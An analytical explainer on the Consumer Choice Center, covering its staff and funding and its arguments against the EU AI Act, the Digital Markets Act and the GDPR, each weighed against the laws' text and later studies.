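# The Consumer Choice Center's criticism of the EU AI Act and Brussels digital regulation

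## What is the Consumer Choice Center, and what did it publish about the AI Act?

The Consumer Choice Center ("the Center") is a free-market advocacy group based in Washington, D.C. It campaigns in the name of consumers against rules it considers paternalistic or hostile to innovation, on subjects including sugar taxes, vaping, farming, air travel and digital technology. In late 2023 and early 2024 it criticised the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, arguing that it would stifle innovation and that other countries would not copy it.

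The Center has made a similar case against two older EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The GDPR has governed how organisations collect and use personal data since May 2018. The DMA, adopted in 2022, sets rules of conduct in advance for the largest digital platforms, which the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers".

The Center's known writing on the AI Act consists of just three short texts, and only one of them is mainly about the Act.

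### Origins and staff

Students For Liberty, an American libertarian organisation, launched the Consumer Choice Center as a project in February 2017. The Center became independent in 2020, according to its *About Us* page. It now has 501(c)(4) status, the US tax category for social welfare organisations, which can lobby far more freely than charities.

Politico, in a 2017 item that the Consumer Choice Center reposted, said that Berlin regulators' shutdown of the ride-hailing company Uber was "the key trigger" for Frederik Roeder, the organisation's director, to found it. According to Roeder's account in FTN News, a small group printed signs reading "Uber on!" and provoked taxi drivers until the police had to escort the group away. Roeder concluded that consumers who love choice had no organised lobby, and that companies were not used to supporting consumers on policies that would benefit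 both. Politico presented the new organisation as a challenger to BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, a federation of national consumer groups that was then 55 years old.

The Center says it represents consumers in over 100 countries and has "tens of thousands" of members. Its website has listed addresses in Washington, Brussels, London, Kuala Lumpur and Ottawa, although its *European Union* page showed no Brussels office in January 2026.

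Three staff members matter for the Center's work on EU technology policy. Maria Chaplia, a research manager, wrote about the EU's digital rules in March 2021, shortly before the AI Act was proposed. Yaël Ossowski, the deputy director, has been with the Center since its founding and writes mostly for American readers. Eglė Markevičiūtė, its head of digital and innovation policy, came from government. According to the Consumer Choice Center's biography *Eglė Markevičiūtė*, she was a registered lobbyist between 2017 and 2020 and then a deputy minister of economy and innovation in Lithuania. In *Neringa Morozaitė-Rasmussen to become new deputy minister*, the ministry credited her decisions with helping to establish the country's Innovation Agency.

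Markevičiūtė had ties to the Center's parent organisation before her ministerial career. CYBERSEC Forum's conference profile *Eglė Markevičiūtė (onsite)* (2021) names her as a co-founder of European Students For Liberty in 2011. Roeder also helped found the European branch of Students For Liberty.

### Funding

The Center says it takes money from corporations, individuals and foundations but refuses government funding. Supporters can buy yearly memberships at silver, gold or platinum level. Its *About Us* page lists the industries that have funded it "in the past and currently", including energy, nicotine, alcohol, airlines, agriculture, chemicals, banking, cryptocurrencies and "digital". The page doesn't name any companies or give amounts. A newer version, titled *Who We Are* and online in June 2026, omits the list.

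"Digital" was already on the list before the Center wrote about the AI Act. In July 2023, DeSmog's *US Oil-Linked Pressure Group Attacks EU Green Policies, Breaks Lobbying Rules* (2023), an investigation by a news site that tracks climate lobbying, quoted a version of the list that included it. That version did not mention nicotine, although tobacco companies had supported the Center for years by then, so the list is a poor guide to who funds the Center.

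The fullest account of named donors concerns tobacco. Tobacco Tactics' *Consumer Choice Center*, a profile by tobacco-control researchers at the University of Bath, records the following:

- Japan Tobacco International co-funded the launch event and was a member in 2017.
- Philip Morris International gave money, as the Center itself stated in 2018.
- Altria has donated every year from 2018.
- British American Tobacco has contributed since 2019.
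- The Atlas Network, an alliance of free-market think tanks, gave a grant of €14,000 in 2018.

The profile names no technology companies, but it was written to trace tobacco money, so their absence is weak evidence.

In April 2017, the Center joined the EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their spending and sources of income. According to Tobacco Tactics, the Center declared close to €7.8 million in donations from unspecified sources over its first two years, about €1 million for 2019 and no funding at all for 2021. LobbyFacts' *Consumer Choice Center (CCC)*, a copy of the register entry with figures for 2020, lists 16 lobbyists, the equivalent of 13 full-time staff, and no named donors. It also lists two meetings with senior Commission officials, one about aviation and one about genetically modified organisms. AI is not among the EU files the Center said it was targeting.

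In May 2022 the register's secretariat removed the Center after a quality check. New rules had recently begun to require such groups to declare any funding source that supplied more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget. DeSmog asked the Center whether its removal was connected to the new rules and received no answer. DeSmog found that the Center had meanwhile published almost 50 articles on EU issues. Campaigners told the site that this appeared to break the register's rules, which are not legally binding. EUobserver published the same investigation under the title *Revealed*.

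The Center says it has taken money from the digital sector, but the public record does not establish which companies paid, how much they gave or whether any of it supported the work on the AI Act. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) names the recipients of the largest contributions from its US policy team, including free-market groups such as the Cato Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The Center is not on that list, which would not show a smaller payment, one from a European office or one from an earlier year.

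### The AI Act up to its adoption

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each prepared amendments, then agreed on the final text with the Commission in closed negotiations known as a trilogue.

At its core the Act is a product-safety law, as Kaminski and Selbst (2025) classify it in their guide for lawyers. It sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose and attaches different duties to each tier:

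| Tier | What the Act requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may sell or use the system | Software that ranks citizens by their social behaviour and penalises those with low scores |
| High-risk | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other checks | Software that marks exams or sifts job applications |
| Transparency-only | People must know that they are dealing with AI | A customer-service chatbot |
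| Minimal-risk | No new duties | A spam filter |

The original proposal already included the bans and the high-risk category. Amnesty International's *Proposed legislation too weak to protect us from dangerous AI systems* (2021) welcomed the ban on social scoring but called for a complete ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *It doesn't have fundamental rights front and center*, an interview with a digital-rights campaigner, listed education, law enforcement and border control among the high-risk areas. These early critics wanted a stricter law, but the Center later objected that the law was too strict.

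The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose AI models (such as those behind ChatGPT), which can perform many tasks and be built into other companies' products. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, when people usually called these models "foundation models". Under the final Act, every provider must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

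Negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament voted for it on 13 March, the Council adopted it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August. Most of its duties were to apply in stages over the next two years, as the International Bar Association explained in *Navigating AI regulation* (2025), but a later amendment postponed some of them.

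### The Center's texts on the Act

The Center's three known texts appeared within about three months of one another:

- Early November 2023: Ossowski, in The National Interest's *Biden’s AI “Collaboration” With Europe Will Hurt Innovation*, criticised President Joe Biden's executive order on AI as an import of Europe's approach.
- About December 2023: Markevičiūtė, in *Britain’s pro-innovation approach will help strengthen its global AI position*, praised the British government in The Brussels Times for holding back from new AI legislation and urged it not to repeat the EU's mistakes.
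- 5 February 2024: The Consumer Choice Center (2024) issued a statement in which Markevičiūtė predicted that the Act would stifle innovation and Ossowski argued that the rest of the world was not following it.

The Brussels Times article has no date, but it was probably written between 30 November and 8 December 2023. Markevičiūtė says the British framework, which the government published in March 2023, was introduced "earlier this year". She also mentions a recent Microsoft investment of £2.5 billion in Britain, which the company announced on 30 November. She describes the rules for foundation models as still under discussion, which suggests she wrote before the deal of 8 December. If so, the two articles dealt with a draft, and only the February statement responded to an agreed text.

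There is no sign that the Center addressed the proposal in the proposal's first two years. Chaplia's post, *Will new EU digital regulations lead us to innovation or stagnation?*, appeared on 12 March 2021, almost six weeks before the Commission published its draft. Between then and the end of 2022, the posts on the Consumer Choice Center's EU page covered a carbon tax, the EU's own revenues, pay transparency, phone chargers and cryptocurrency. The register entry mentions AI only as a reason to invest in digital infrastructure.

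The Center's European podcast covered the subject later. My Podcast Data's *Explorez tous les épisodes de The ConsEUmer Podcast* lists a segment on AI regulation from 13 July 2023, and Play Podcasts' *The ConsEUmer Podcast* lists an episode on encryption and AI from 4 July 2024. The notes to the 2024 episode include a complaint that EU regulators were again doing "more harm than good". In May 2024 the Center also announced EU Tech Loop, a separate European technology policy project, so some later comment on the Act may have appeared there.

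On the Consumer Choice Center's main site, the February 2024 statement is the oldest item tagged *artificial intelligence* and the only one about the EU. The later posts concern American matters such as state AI laws and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In April 2026, however, the Center told the German parliament's lobby register that AI rules were among the digital rules on which it lobbies (Lobbyregister, *Für digitale Verbraucherrechte, Privatsphäre und innovationsfreundliche Plattformregeln*, 2026).

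The three texts were published in different ways. The National Interest, an American foreign-policy magazine, ran Ossowski's piece as an ordinary opinion article, and the Center reposted it. The Brussels Times marked Markevičiūtė's article "Promoted by Consumer Choice Center", the kind of label that newspapers put on sponsored content, but her biography on the Center's site lists it among her "media highlights". The Center issued the February statement as a press release, and at least one other outlet republished it with a short introduction for start-ups that have to comply with both British financial rules and EU law.

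The statement also drew a sceptical response from Biometric Update, a trade news site for the biometrics industry. Its article *Taking shots at the AI Act from the biometric sidelines* called the Center a little-known "libertarian pressure group" with more to say for businesses than for their customers. The article offered no evidence about funding, and it paraphrased the Center loosely, as claiming that China ignores even its own market rules. Ossowski had said only that China had not finished its AI law and was unlikely to enforce it strictly against companies. Still, the article's description of the Center fits what the Center discloses about its supporters, and it did not come from a rival in the consumer movement.

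The Center responds to such criticism by saying that it gives funders no influence over editorial decisions. Tobacco Tactics reports that, under the Center's code of ethics, supporters see campaigns and articles only when the public does. These commitments concern the content of its work and leave open how money affects its choice of subjects. The Center is fairly frank about this, saying that it usually picks "select pressing issues", secures funding and then runs larger campaigns on them.

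## What did the Center say was wrong with the AI Act, and do its arguments hold?

In its three texts, the Center argued that the AI Act would tie companies up in paperwork, shield large firms from new competitors and regulate AI technology itself instead of its uses. It also implied that consumers would have less choice. The Center misread the law on several points, including how regulatory sandboxes work and who decides a product's risk tier. Its argument about the burden on small firms has better support, although most of the evidence appeared after it wrote.

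### Compliance lists and "controlled innovation"

In the Consumer Choice Center's February 2024 statement, Markevičiūtė argued that innovation needs "room and tolerance for experimentation and risk". She said the Act would shift companies' attention to "extensive compliance lists" and leave them only "controlled innovation" in regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. She called these "experimentation in a vacuum for up to 6 months". The Commission had just presented a support package for start-ups, including supercomputers and up to €4 billion of investment until 2027. Markevičiūtė replied that money could never make up for lost freedom.

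The list of duties is certainly long for high-risk systems. The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name, must:

- identify and reduce the system's risks, and keep reviewing them
- check the quality of the training data, including for bias
- write technical documentation and keep logs
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- make it accurate, robust and secure against attack
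- run a quality-management system
- assess whether the system complies before selling it
- monitor it in use and report serious incidents.

Most AI products fall outside this tier. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, expected high-risk uses to be a small minority and noted that other applications face few duties, mostly about transparency. Many of the high-risk duties also leave room for judgement. For example, a provider has to reduce risks only until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Meyers is the research director of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, universities and technology companies.

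The Center put no figure on the cost of compliance. The most detailed later evidence on how companies experience it is in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025). The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it. The study draws on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, and on a workshop held afterward. Most participants supported the Act's aims, but companies reported longer development times, and some were avoiding high-risk products altogether. The online bank N26 said that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with German banking rules. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, complained of having to keep "20 or 50 required documents" up to date.

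These accounts support Markevičiūtė's claim that compliance draws effort away from other work. They don't show how common the problem is or what it costs on average, because the researchers chose participants for their range of views, not at random. The companies were also describing their preparations for high-risk duties that did not yet apply. The head of research at Empion, a recruitment-technology company, called the requirements "by no means unfeasible" for her own firm but said that compliance was virtually impossible for smaller ones.

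Markevičiūtė's account of sandboxes is much weaker. The six-month limit comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, which covers tests of high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside sandboxes. Even there, a company can extend the test by another six months if it notifies the authority first. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the length of a sandbox project must suit its complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. Small firms can take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs, and must receive a decision within three months of applying.

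Sandboxes can include supervised testing in real-world conditions, so they need not be a "vacuum" either. Developers can also build and test systems in their own laboratories without entering a sandbox, because most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a system on the market or into use. A company does need approval to test a high-risk system on real users outside a sandbox, but if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can treat its plan as approved unless national law provides otherwise.

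About two months before the statement, Markevičiūtė had praised Britain's AI sandbox in The Brussels Times, calling sandboxes "one of the best catalysts of invention and business development". The two positions can be reconciled, because some sandboxes suspend certain rules for participants, whereas the EU's version mainly offers guidance on how to obey them. Participants in the EU version who follow the agreed plan and the regulator's advice in good faith are safe from fines, but this protection adds little for laboratory tests, since most of the duties do not apply to them anyway. Britain also had no general AI law, so its sandbox did not have to compensate for one. Markevičiūtė made none of these distinctions in the statement.

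A stronger complaint would have been that the help arrived late. Member states originally had until August 2026 to open a sandbox, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave them another year. Its preamble says that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Legislators therefore postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The preamble supports the Center's claim that the burden was heavy, but attributes much of it to poor preparation, which the Center had not mentioned.

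### Risk classification and the advantage of large firms

Ossowski wrote in The National Interest in November 2023 that certain applications would have to undergo "a rigorous registration process" to determine whether their risk was unacceptable, high, limited or minimal. He argued that this would restrict a fast-changing industry and give established companies an advantage.

Under the final Act, no regulator sorts products into tiers before they go on sale. The provider compares its product with the uses listed in the law and classifies it. Registration comes afterwards, and only for some systems. Four products show how this works:

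| Product | Tier | Registration | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Minimal risk | None | None specific to the product |
| Customer chatbot | Transparency-only | None | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| CV-screening tool | High-risk | The provider enters it in an EU database | The full list for high-risk systems |
| Very large general-purpose model | Systemic risk | The provider notifies the Commission | Documentation, testing, incident reports and security |

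The maker of the spam filter has only a general duty to help its staff understand AI, and the Omnibus softened that duty. The chatbot's transparency duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The CV-screening tool comes closest to what Ossowski described. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains. Even so, the provider checks its own compliance, since only biometric systems on the Act's high-risk list may need an assessment by an outside body.

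Some products in a listed area can avoid the high-risk tier if they pose no significant risk. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify. Its provider must still record the reasons, show them to the authorities on request and register the product. In the Omnibus, the European Union kept this registration but reduced the information required. Registration is an administrative task, and an odd one for a product that the law treats as low-risk, but it records the provider's decision rather than replacing it with a regulator's.

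BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, had objected to the law for almost the opposite reason. It complained in *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021) that the Commission relied too heavily on companies to assess themselves.

Ossowski's point about large firms does not depend on his account of registration. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs legal advice, documentation and a quality-management system whether it has ten customers or ten million. A large company can spread that cost over more sales. Ossowski added that EU regulators were already used to dealing with companies such as Meta and Google. He also cited Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's early AI project, who had accused established AI companies of stoking fear of human extinction to get rules that would keep competitors out.

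The interviews by Hacker and colleagues support the argument about fixed costs. The head of a health-technology start-up said that a new company in a high-risk field had to hire a regulatory officer "from day one", along with its chief technology officer. Other interviewees saw customers turning to large suppliers, which the customers assumed were more likely to comply. Several companies feared that American technology firms would benefit most because they could absorb the costs more easily.

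The Act has always included some relief for small firms, and the Omnibus widened it:

- Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which outside assessors must accept.
- Their quality-management systems can be simpler. This option was previously open only to firms in the smallest size class.
- They get priority access to sandboxes and lower caps on fines.

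Most of these measures now also cover "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The technology trade association ACT said in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that its members had found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. It welcomed the Omnibus for easing several of those concerns.

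The relief mostly reduces paperwork. A small company that sells a CV-screening tool still has to control bias, allow human oversight and provide the same level of protection as a large one. Meyers expected these requirements to be the main burden, and they would remain even after lawmakers cut reporting. Ossowski's argument therefore holds up fairly well for start-ups in high-risk fields. It fails for spam filters and most chatbots, whose makers have little to comply with. The opposite is true of the largest AI models, where the heaviest duties fall on the few companies that can afford to train them.

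### From product safety to regulating the technology

Markevičiūtė took her argument about foundation models from Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. Mensch had written on Twitter that the Act began as a law on product safety and applications of AI, but would now regulate the core technology. Markevičiūtė concluded that the Act had become "a significant obstacle to further innovation". Mistral develops foundation models, so Mensch was objecting to rules that would bind his own company.

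The Center's account of the history is broadly right. Kaminski and Selbst classify the Act as a product-safety law at its core and say that the later provisions on general-purpose AI "depart from this framework". Meyers traces those provisions to the final negotiations, when lawmakers were reacting to the success of ChatGPT.

The case against this change is that a model has no single purpose. The same model can draft a birthday greeting or rank job applicants, and the danger comes from how it is used. One company that Hacker and colleagues interviewed compared the rules to regulating computers because somebody might type a ransom note on one. Another said a law about products would have made it clear that whoever sold the product was responsible.

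The argument's importance depends on what the Act requires of model developers. Article 53 sets out the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, doesn't have to supply the documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider loses this exemption and must also meet the extra duties in Article 55. None of these rules requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a model. Meyers also points out that providers must "mitigate" systemic risks, not eliminate them.

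The threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 computing operations in training, is easier to criticise. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations is to multiply a model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25, and the extra duties would apply even if people used the model for the same things.

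Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that the threshold departs significantly from the principle that law should not favour one technology over another. They warn that it may soon become a poor measure of risk, because developers are learning to build capable models with less training, for example by having a small model learn from a large one. CERRE published the paper with support or input from the Belgian telecoms regulator IBPT, the technology company TCS, and Amazon and Microsoft, which both have a direct commercial interest in how the EU regulates models.

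Even if the threshold is flawed, there is still a case for regulating models. A small firm might build a CV-screening tool on another company's model that learned a bias from its training data. The firm can test for the bias and perhaps filter the results, but it cannot inspect the data or retrain the model. BMW told Hacker and colleagues that only the original developer can meet some duties, such as those on copyright and cybersecurity. A legal-technology firm said it had no real insight into how open-source models were trained, which made compliance in high-risk uses extremely difficult. If the law regulated only finished products, these firms would be responsible for faults they could not see or fix. The Center's concern for start-ups is therefore a reason to put some duties on model developers.

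Dividing duties between model developers and the companies that adapt their models remains difficult. A developer can't foresee every use, and a company that adapts a model may become responsible for duties it can't perform. The Omnibus deals with part of the problem. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk product, the original provider must now share documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this by clearly stating that nobody may put the system to high-risk use.

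### Consumer choice

The Center campaigns in the name of consumers but said little about them. Markevičiūtė's article in The Brussels Times mentions consumers only in the Center's name, and neither she nor Ossowski mentions them in their quotes in the February statement. Ossowski's article in The National Interest comes closest to discussing them, with a remark that America's tolerance for risk has produced "surplus value for consumers".

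To show that the Act reduces choice, the Center would have to establish that the Act raises companies' costs, that those costs lead companies to delay, withdraw or abandon products, and that consumers end up with fewer or worse options as a result, rather than buying a similar product from another company.

For the first step, the Center asserted that compliance would be burdensome but gave no estimate of the burden. For the second, Ossowski pointed out that the United States had nearly 5,000 AI start-ups and $249 billion in private investment, while Europe lagged far behind. That gap existed before the Act, so the Act cannot have caused it. The Center gave no evidence for the third step.

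The Center made the argument more fully about other laws in a later report. In *Red Tape Loss*, Fernandes and Panzaru (2024) argued that drinks companies would pass on the cost of attached bottle caps to their customers and would have less money to improve their products. In their chapter on AI, they blamed data-protection law and never mentioned the AI Act, which had entered into force four months earlier. They also recommended "Risk-Based Approaches", which is how the AI Act's supporters describe the Act.

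Later research supports part of the chain. The companies interviewed in 2025 reported higher costs, and Meyers wrote that technology firms appeared to have occasionally slowed or paused the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. That is modest support for the second step. The third step remains the weakest. Hacker and colleagues interviewed companies and civil society groups, not consumers, and a delayed feature harms consumers only if they wanted it and could find no good substitute.

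The idea of consumer choice fits many high-risk systems poorly. Employers, for example, choose the software that sifts job applications. Applicants can't switch to a fairer product and may not know that the software exists. More competition between suppliers would help them only if employers cared about the same things as applicants. The Center's argument works better for products that people choose for themselves, such as phone assistants, but most of these fall outside the high-risk tier.

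BEUC also argued from consumers' interests but reached the opposite conclusion. In 2021 it said the proposal left out everyday products such as smart thermostats, and AI used to assess risk in health insurance. It objected that the ban on manipulative AI covered only physical and psychological harm, so a system that tricked people out of money could escape it. It also said consumers would have no right to contest an automated decision and no remedy when something went wrong.

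Some of this had changed by the time negotiators reached their deal. In *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), published the next day, BEUC welcomed the right to complain to an authority and to seek compensation as a group, and was pleased that insurance now counted as high-risk. It still called the result "underwhelming". Toys and virtual assistants remained largely unregulated, companies could still sell systems that claim to read people's emotions, and nobody had to commission an independent audit of the models behind ChatGPT. BEUC thought the rules were too weak to earn people's trust, whereas Markevičiūtė thought they would hinder innovation.

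The Center treated documentation as a cost, but Tech Policy Press' *Europe is looking to water down AI protections. It should reinforce them* argues that documentation and registration can help people seek redress when it is hard to see how an algorithm works. That benefit depends on access to the information, and civil society groups told Hacker and colleagues that the public would see very little of it.

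BEUC rejects the idea that consumers must trade protection for better products. Reyna (2025), in *Our takeaway from the AI Action Summit*, argued that consumer protection would help AI adoption. This is also a causal claim, and the company interviews offer some evidence against it: several firms said that business customers were putting off buying AI for fear of breaking the rules. Much of that fear came from uncertainty about what the rules required, and clearer guidance could reduce that uncertainty without weakening the rules.

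## How does its case against the AI Act connect to its opposition to the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act?

The Center opposed the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act on largely the same grounds. It objected to rules that apply before anyone has shown harm, and it warned that consumers would bear the cost of compliance. It also treated the popularity of large platforms as proof that people benefit from them, and argued that regulation was leaving Europe behind the United States. It made this case most fully against the DMA and used only parts of it against the AI Act:

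| Argument | DMA | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance hold back innovation | Such rules should be few and flexible | Limits on data use slow innovation | Compliance lists crowd out experiments |
| Consumers bear the cost | Higher fees, worse free services, missing features | Time lost to cookie banners | Hardly mentioned |
| Popularity proves benefit | Demand for big platforms "speaks for itself" | Fined companies "deliver value to their users" | Not used |
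| Europe is falling behind | A "digital lag" | European firms struggle in the AI race | Fewer start-ups and less investment |

"Ex-ante" rules forbid or require conduct in advance. The DMA, for example, bars a gatekeeper from ranking its own services above similar ones from competitors, and the Commission does not have to prove that a particular ranking harmed anyone. Under ordinary competition law, an authority investigates a company's conduct case by case and has to show that it damaged competition.

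In *First Bloom* (2025), BEUC favors the DMA's approach because competition cases against large technology companies have taken years and sometimes decades. For example, the Commission fined Google in 2018 over its restrictions on makers of Android phones, but the EU's highest court did not dismiss the company's appeal until July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026).

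The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, while the DMA applied to only seven companies in 2025. Ossowski's argument that the AI Act favours established companies could therefore also apply to the GDPR, but hardly to the DMA, because established companies bear the DMA's costs.

### Early conditions for the DMA

The Consumer Choice Center's *Digital Single Market* page lists three articles by Maria Chaplia on competition in digital markets. In September 2020 she opposed giving the Commission a new competition tool. She then wrote two articles, with much identical wording, on the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online content and advertising. The first is dated 15 December 2020, the day the Commission presented both proposals, and the second is dated 12 January 2021.

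Chaplia called the Commission's approach "punitive" and described its investigations of Facebook and Amazon as a "witchhunt". But she did not reject the DMA outright. In the January article, which the Consumer Choice Center posted, she accepted ex-ante rules if they were concise, flexible and limited to gatekeepers. She suggested a code of conduct with "specific blacklisted practices" as a possible compromise, as long as it did not make compliance too expensive.

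The final law met some of these conditions. It applies only to designated gatekeepers and lists what they must and must not do. It also gives the Commission strong investigative powers, which Chaplia had called "extremely dangerous", and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Both articles also contain the Center's clearest statement of the argument from popularity. Chaplia wrote that "unmatched demand" for digital services showed the platforms were doing something right, and that this should be enough for the Commission.

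High demand shows that people prefer a service to the alternatives they have, but not what they would choose if they had better ones or if the company had not steered them towards its own products. Before the DMA, for instance, people who wanted a Google account had to use a Gmail address, according to BEUC. Some of Gmail's popularity therefore came from Google's rules for opening an account.

Chaplia came close to conceding this in December 2020. In the version posted by the Consumer Choice Center, she wrote that lock-in was often a conscious choice by consumers "in the absence of a viable alternative". The DMA's supporters wanted to address this lack of alternatives, and Chaplia went on to say that small businesses should find it easier to enter the market. The January version omits the passage on lock-in.

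On 3 March 2021 the Center held an online-policy debate about the two proposals. Chaplia (2021), in *Will new EU digital regulations lead us to innovation or stagnation?*, quoted four speakers:

- Svenja Hahn, a German member of the European Parliament from the liberal Renew Europe group, said the DMA must not become a protectionist tool against companies from certain countries. She also said that fair competition had to be at its centre.
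- Eglė Markevičiūtė, then Lithuania's vice-minister of economy and innovation, spoke in a personal capacity. She wanted more flexible enforcement and said the aim was to protect consumers and small firms, not to restrain platforms as a potential danger.
- Kay Jebelli, of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, supported common rules across the EU but warned against subjective or ambiguous standards.
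- Shane Tews, a visiting fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, contrasted the American question of who is being harmed with Europe's attempt to act before harm occurs.

In the remarks Chaplia quoted, nobody called for abandoning the DMA. Chaplia quoted nobody from a consumer organisation other than the Center and nobody from a small company that depended on a gatekeeper.

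### The 2025 letter to Congress

The Center's position had hardened by 27 August 2025, when Ossowski and James Czerniawski, its head of emerging technology policy, wrote to the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives. In the Center's letter, *The Red, White, and Blocked* (2025), they called the DMA "an industrial policy designed to boost European competitors" at the expense of American firms. They praised President Trump's resistance to EU regulation and urged the United States to use trade tools and diplomacy against such laws. They also asked the committee to consider the AI Act and the GDPR, but only listed them among other European measures and didn't argue separately against either.

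Their main evidence of industrial policy was that five of the seven gatekeepers were based in the United States. Most of the largest platforms are American, so a law aimed at them would bind mostly American companies whatever its purpose. Chaplia had herself asked for the rules to apply only to gatekeepers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had told the committee that the laws applied to any company offering goods or services in the EU. Ossowski and Czerniawski replied that "the early results suggest otherwise".

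They also wrote that Google, Apple and Meta had "already been subjected" to DMA fines, but Google had not. The Commission had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, and in November 2025 BEUC still counted only those two decisions. Google received its first DMA fine, of €890 million, on 23 July 2026, almost 11 months after the letter (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). Its earlier EU fines, including the one over Android, came under ordinary competition law.

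The letter's other examples vary in quality. Ossowski and Czerniawski said that Apple users in Europe were missing features such as iPhone mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a computer. Bauer and Pandya's *What About Us?* supports the general point, reporting that Apple had withheld some AI features and security tools from EU users because of uncertainty about the rules. The study comes from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank that favours open markets.

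But these were Apple's decisions about how to respond to the law, and Apple had an interest in showing that the law had drawbacks. Apple (2025) asked the Commission to repeal the DMA in September 2025. The letter's further claim that "even the latest iOS software updates are blocked" is hard to reconcile with BEUC's account of new options that reached European iPhones through iOS 18.2 and 18.4.

The Google Maps example is stronger. To comply with the ban on favouring its own services, Google removed direct map results from its search pages in Europe, which added a step for users. Bauer and Pandya cite a 2025 study by Pape and Rossi, who found that people then searched for Google Maps more often, while traffic to competing map services did not rise substantially in the short run.

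In their section on the DMA, Ossowski and Czerniawski listed limits on LinkedIn's advertising tools and the removal of posts on X, but by their own description, content moderation and advertising restrictions fall under the DSA. They also complained that the DMA forced Apple and Google to accept other companies' app stores and payment systems. This may create security risks, but it also gives consumers a choice that Apple had denied them.

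### Meta's fine and cookie banners

The Center's criticism of the GDPR relied on similar claims about American companies and lost innovation. In May 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta about $1.3 billion, a record, for transferring personal data to the United States. In 2020, the EU's highest court had struck down the agreement allowing such transfers, and governments had not yet completed a replacement when Meta was fined.

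In the Consumer Choice Center's *EU's whopping $1.3 billion fine shows it's becoming a lonely island*, Ossowski called the fine "retaliatory" and accused the EU of "shaking down tech firms who deliver value to their users". He had a reasonable complaint about timing, since Meta could not change the American laws that had led the court to reject the agreement. The Irish authority had also disagreed with the fine but had to follow a binding decision by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators.

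Ossowski also condemned the EU's "ex-post-facto policing power" and called for "clear rules that anyone can follow". This is hard to reconcile with the Center's objection to ex-ante rules, because companies can know what the law requires only if the rules exist beforehand. The Center could want a few clear rules without contradicting itself, as Chaplia did in 2021, but it would then have to say which ones it would accept.

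*Ban Cookie Banners* (Klonick, 2025) reports that 142 countries had data-privacy laws by 2021, often modelled on the GDPR. The headline's "lonely island" was therefore a poor description of privacy law.

In December 2024 the Center returned to the GDPR in *Red Tape Loss*. Fernandes and Panzaru paired five areas of innovation, most of them American, with European rules they considered wasteful. For example, they contrasted supersonic aircraft with France's ban on some short flights. For AI, they contrasted investment by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft with the GDPR and cookie banners. The comparison shows different activities on each continent, but not that one caused the other.

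Their most striking claim was that Europeans waste 575 million hours a year clicking on cookie banners. They took the figure from *Europeans spend 575 Million hours per year clicking cookie banners* (Brands, 2024), a blog post for Simple Analytics, which sells an alternative to Google's web-analytics service. Brands credited it to Legiscope, which sells privacy-compliance software. Both companies therefore had products to sell to businesses worried about cookies or privacy rules.

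Divided among the EU's roughly 450 million people, the total comes to about 1.3 hours each per year:

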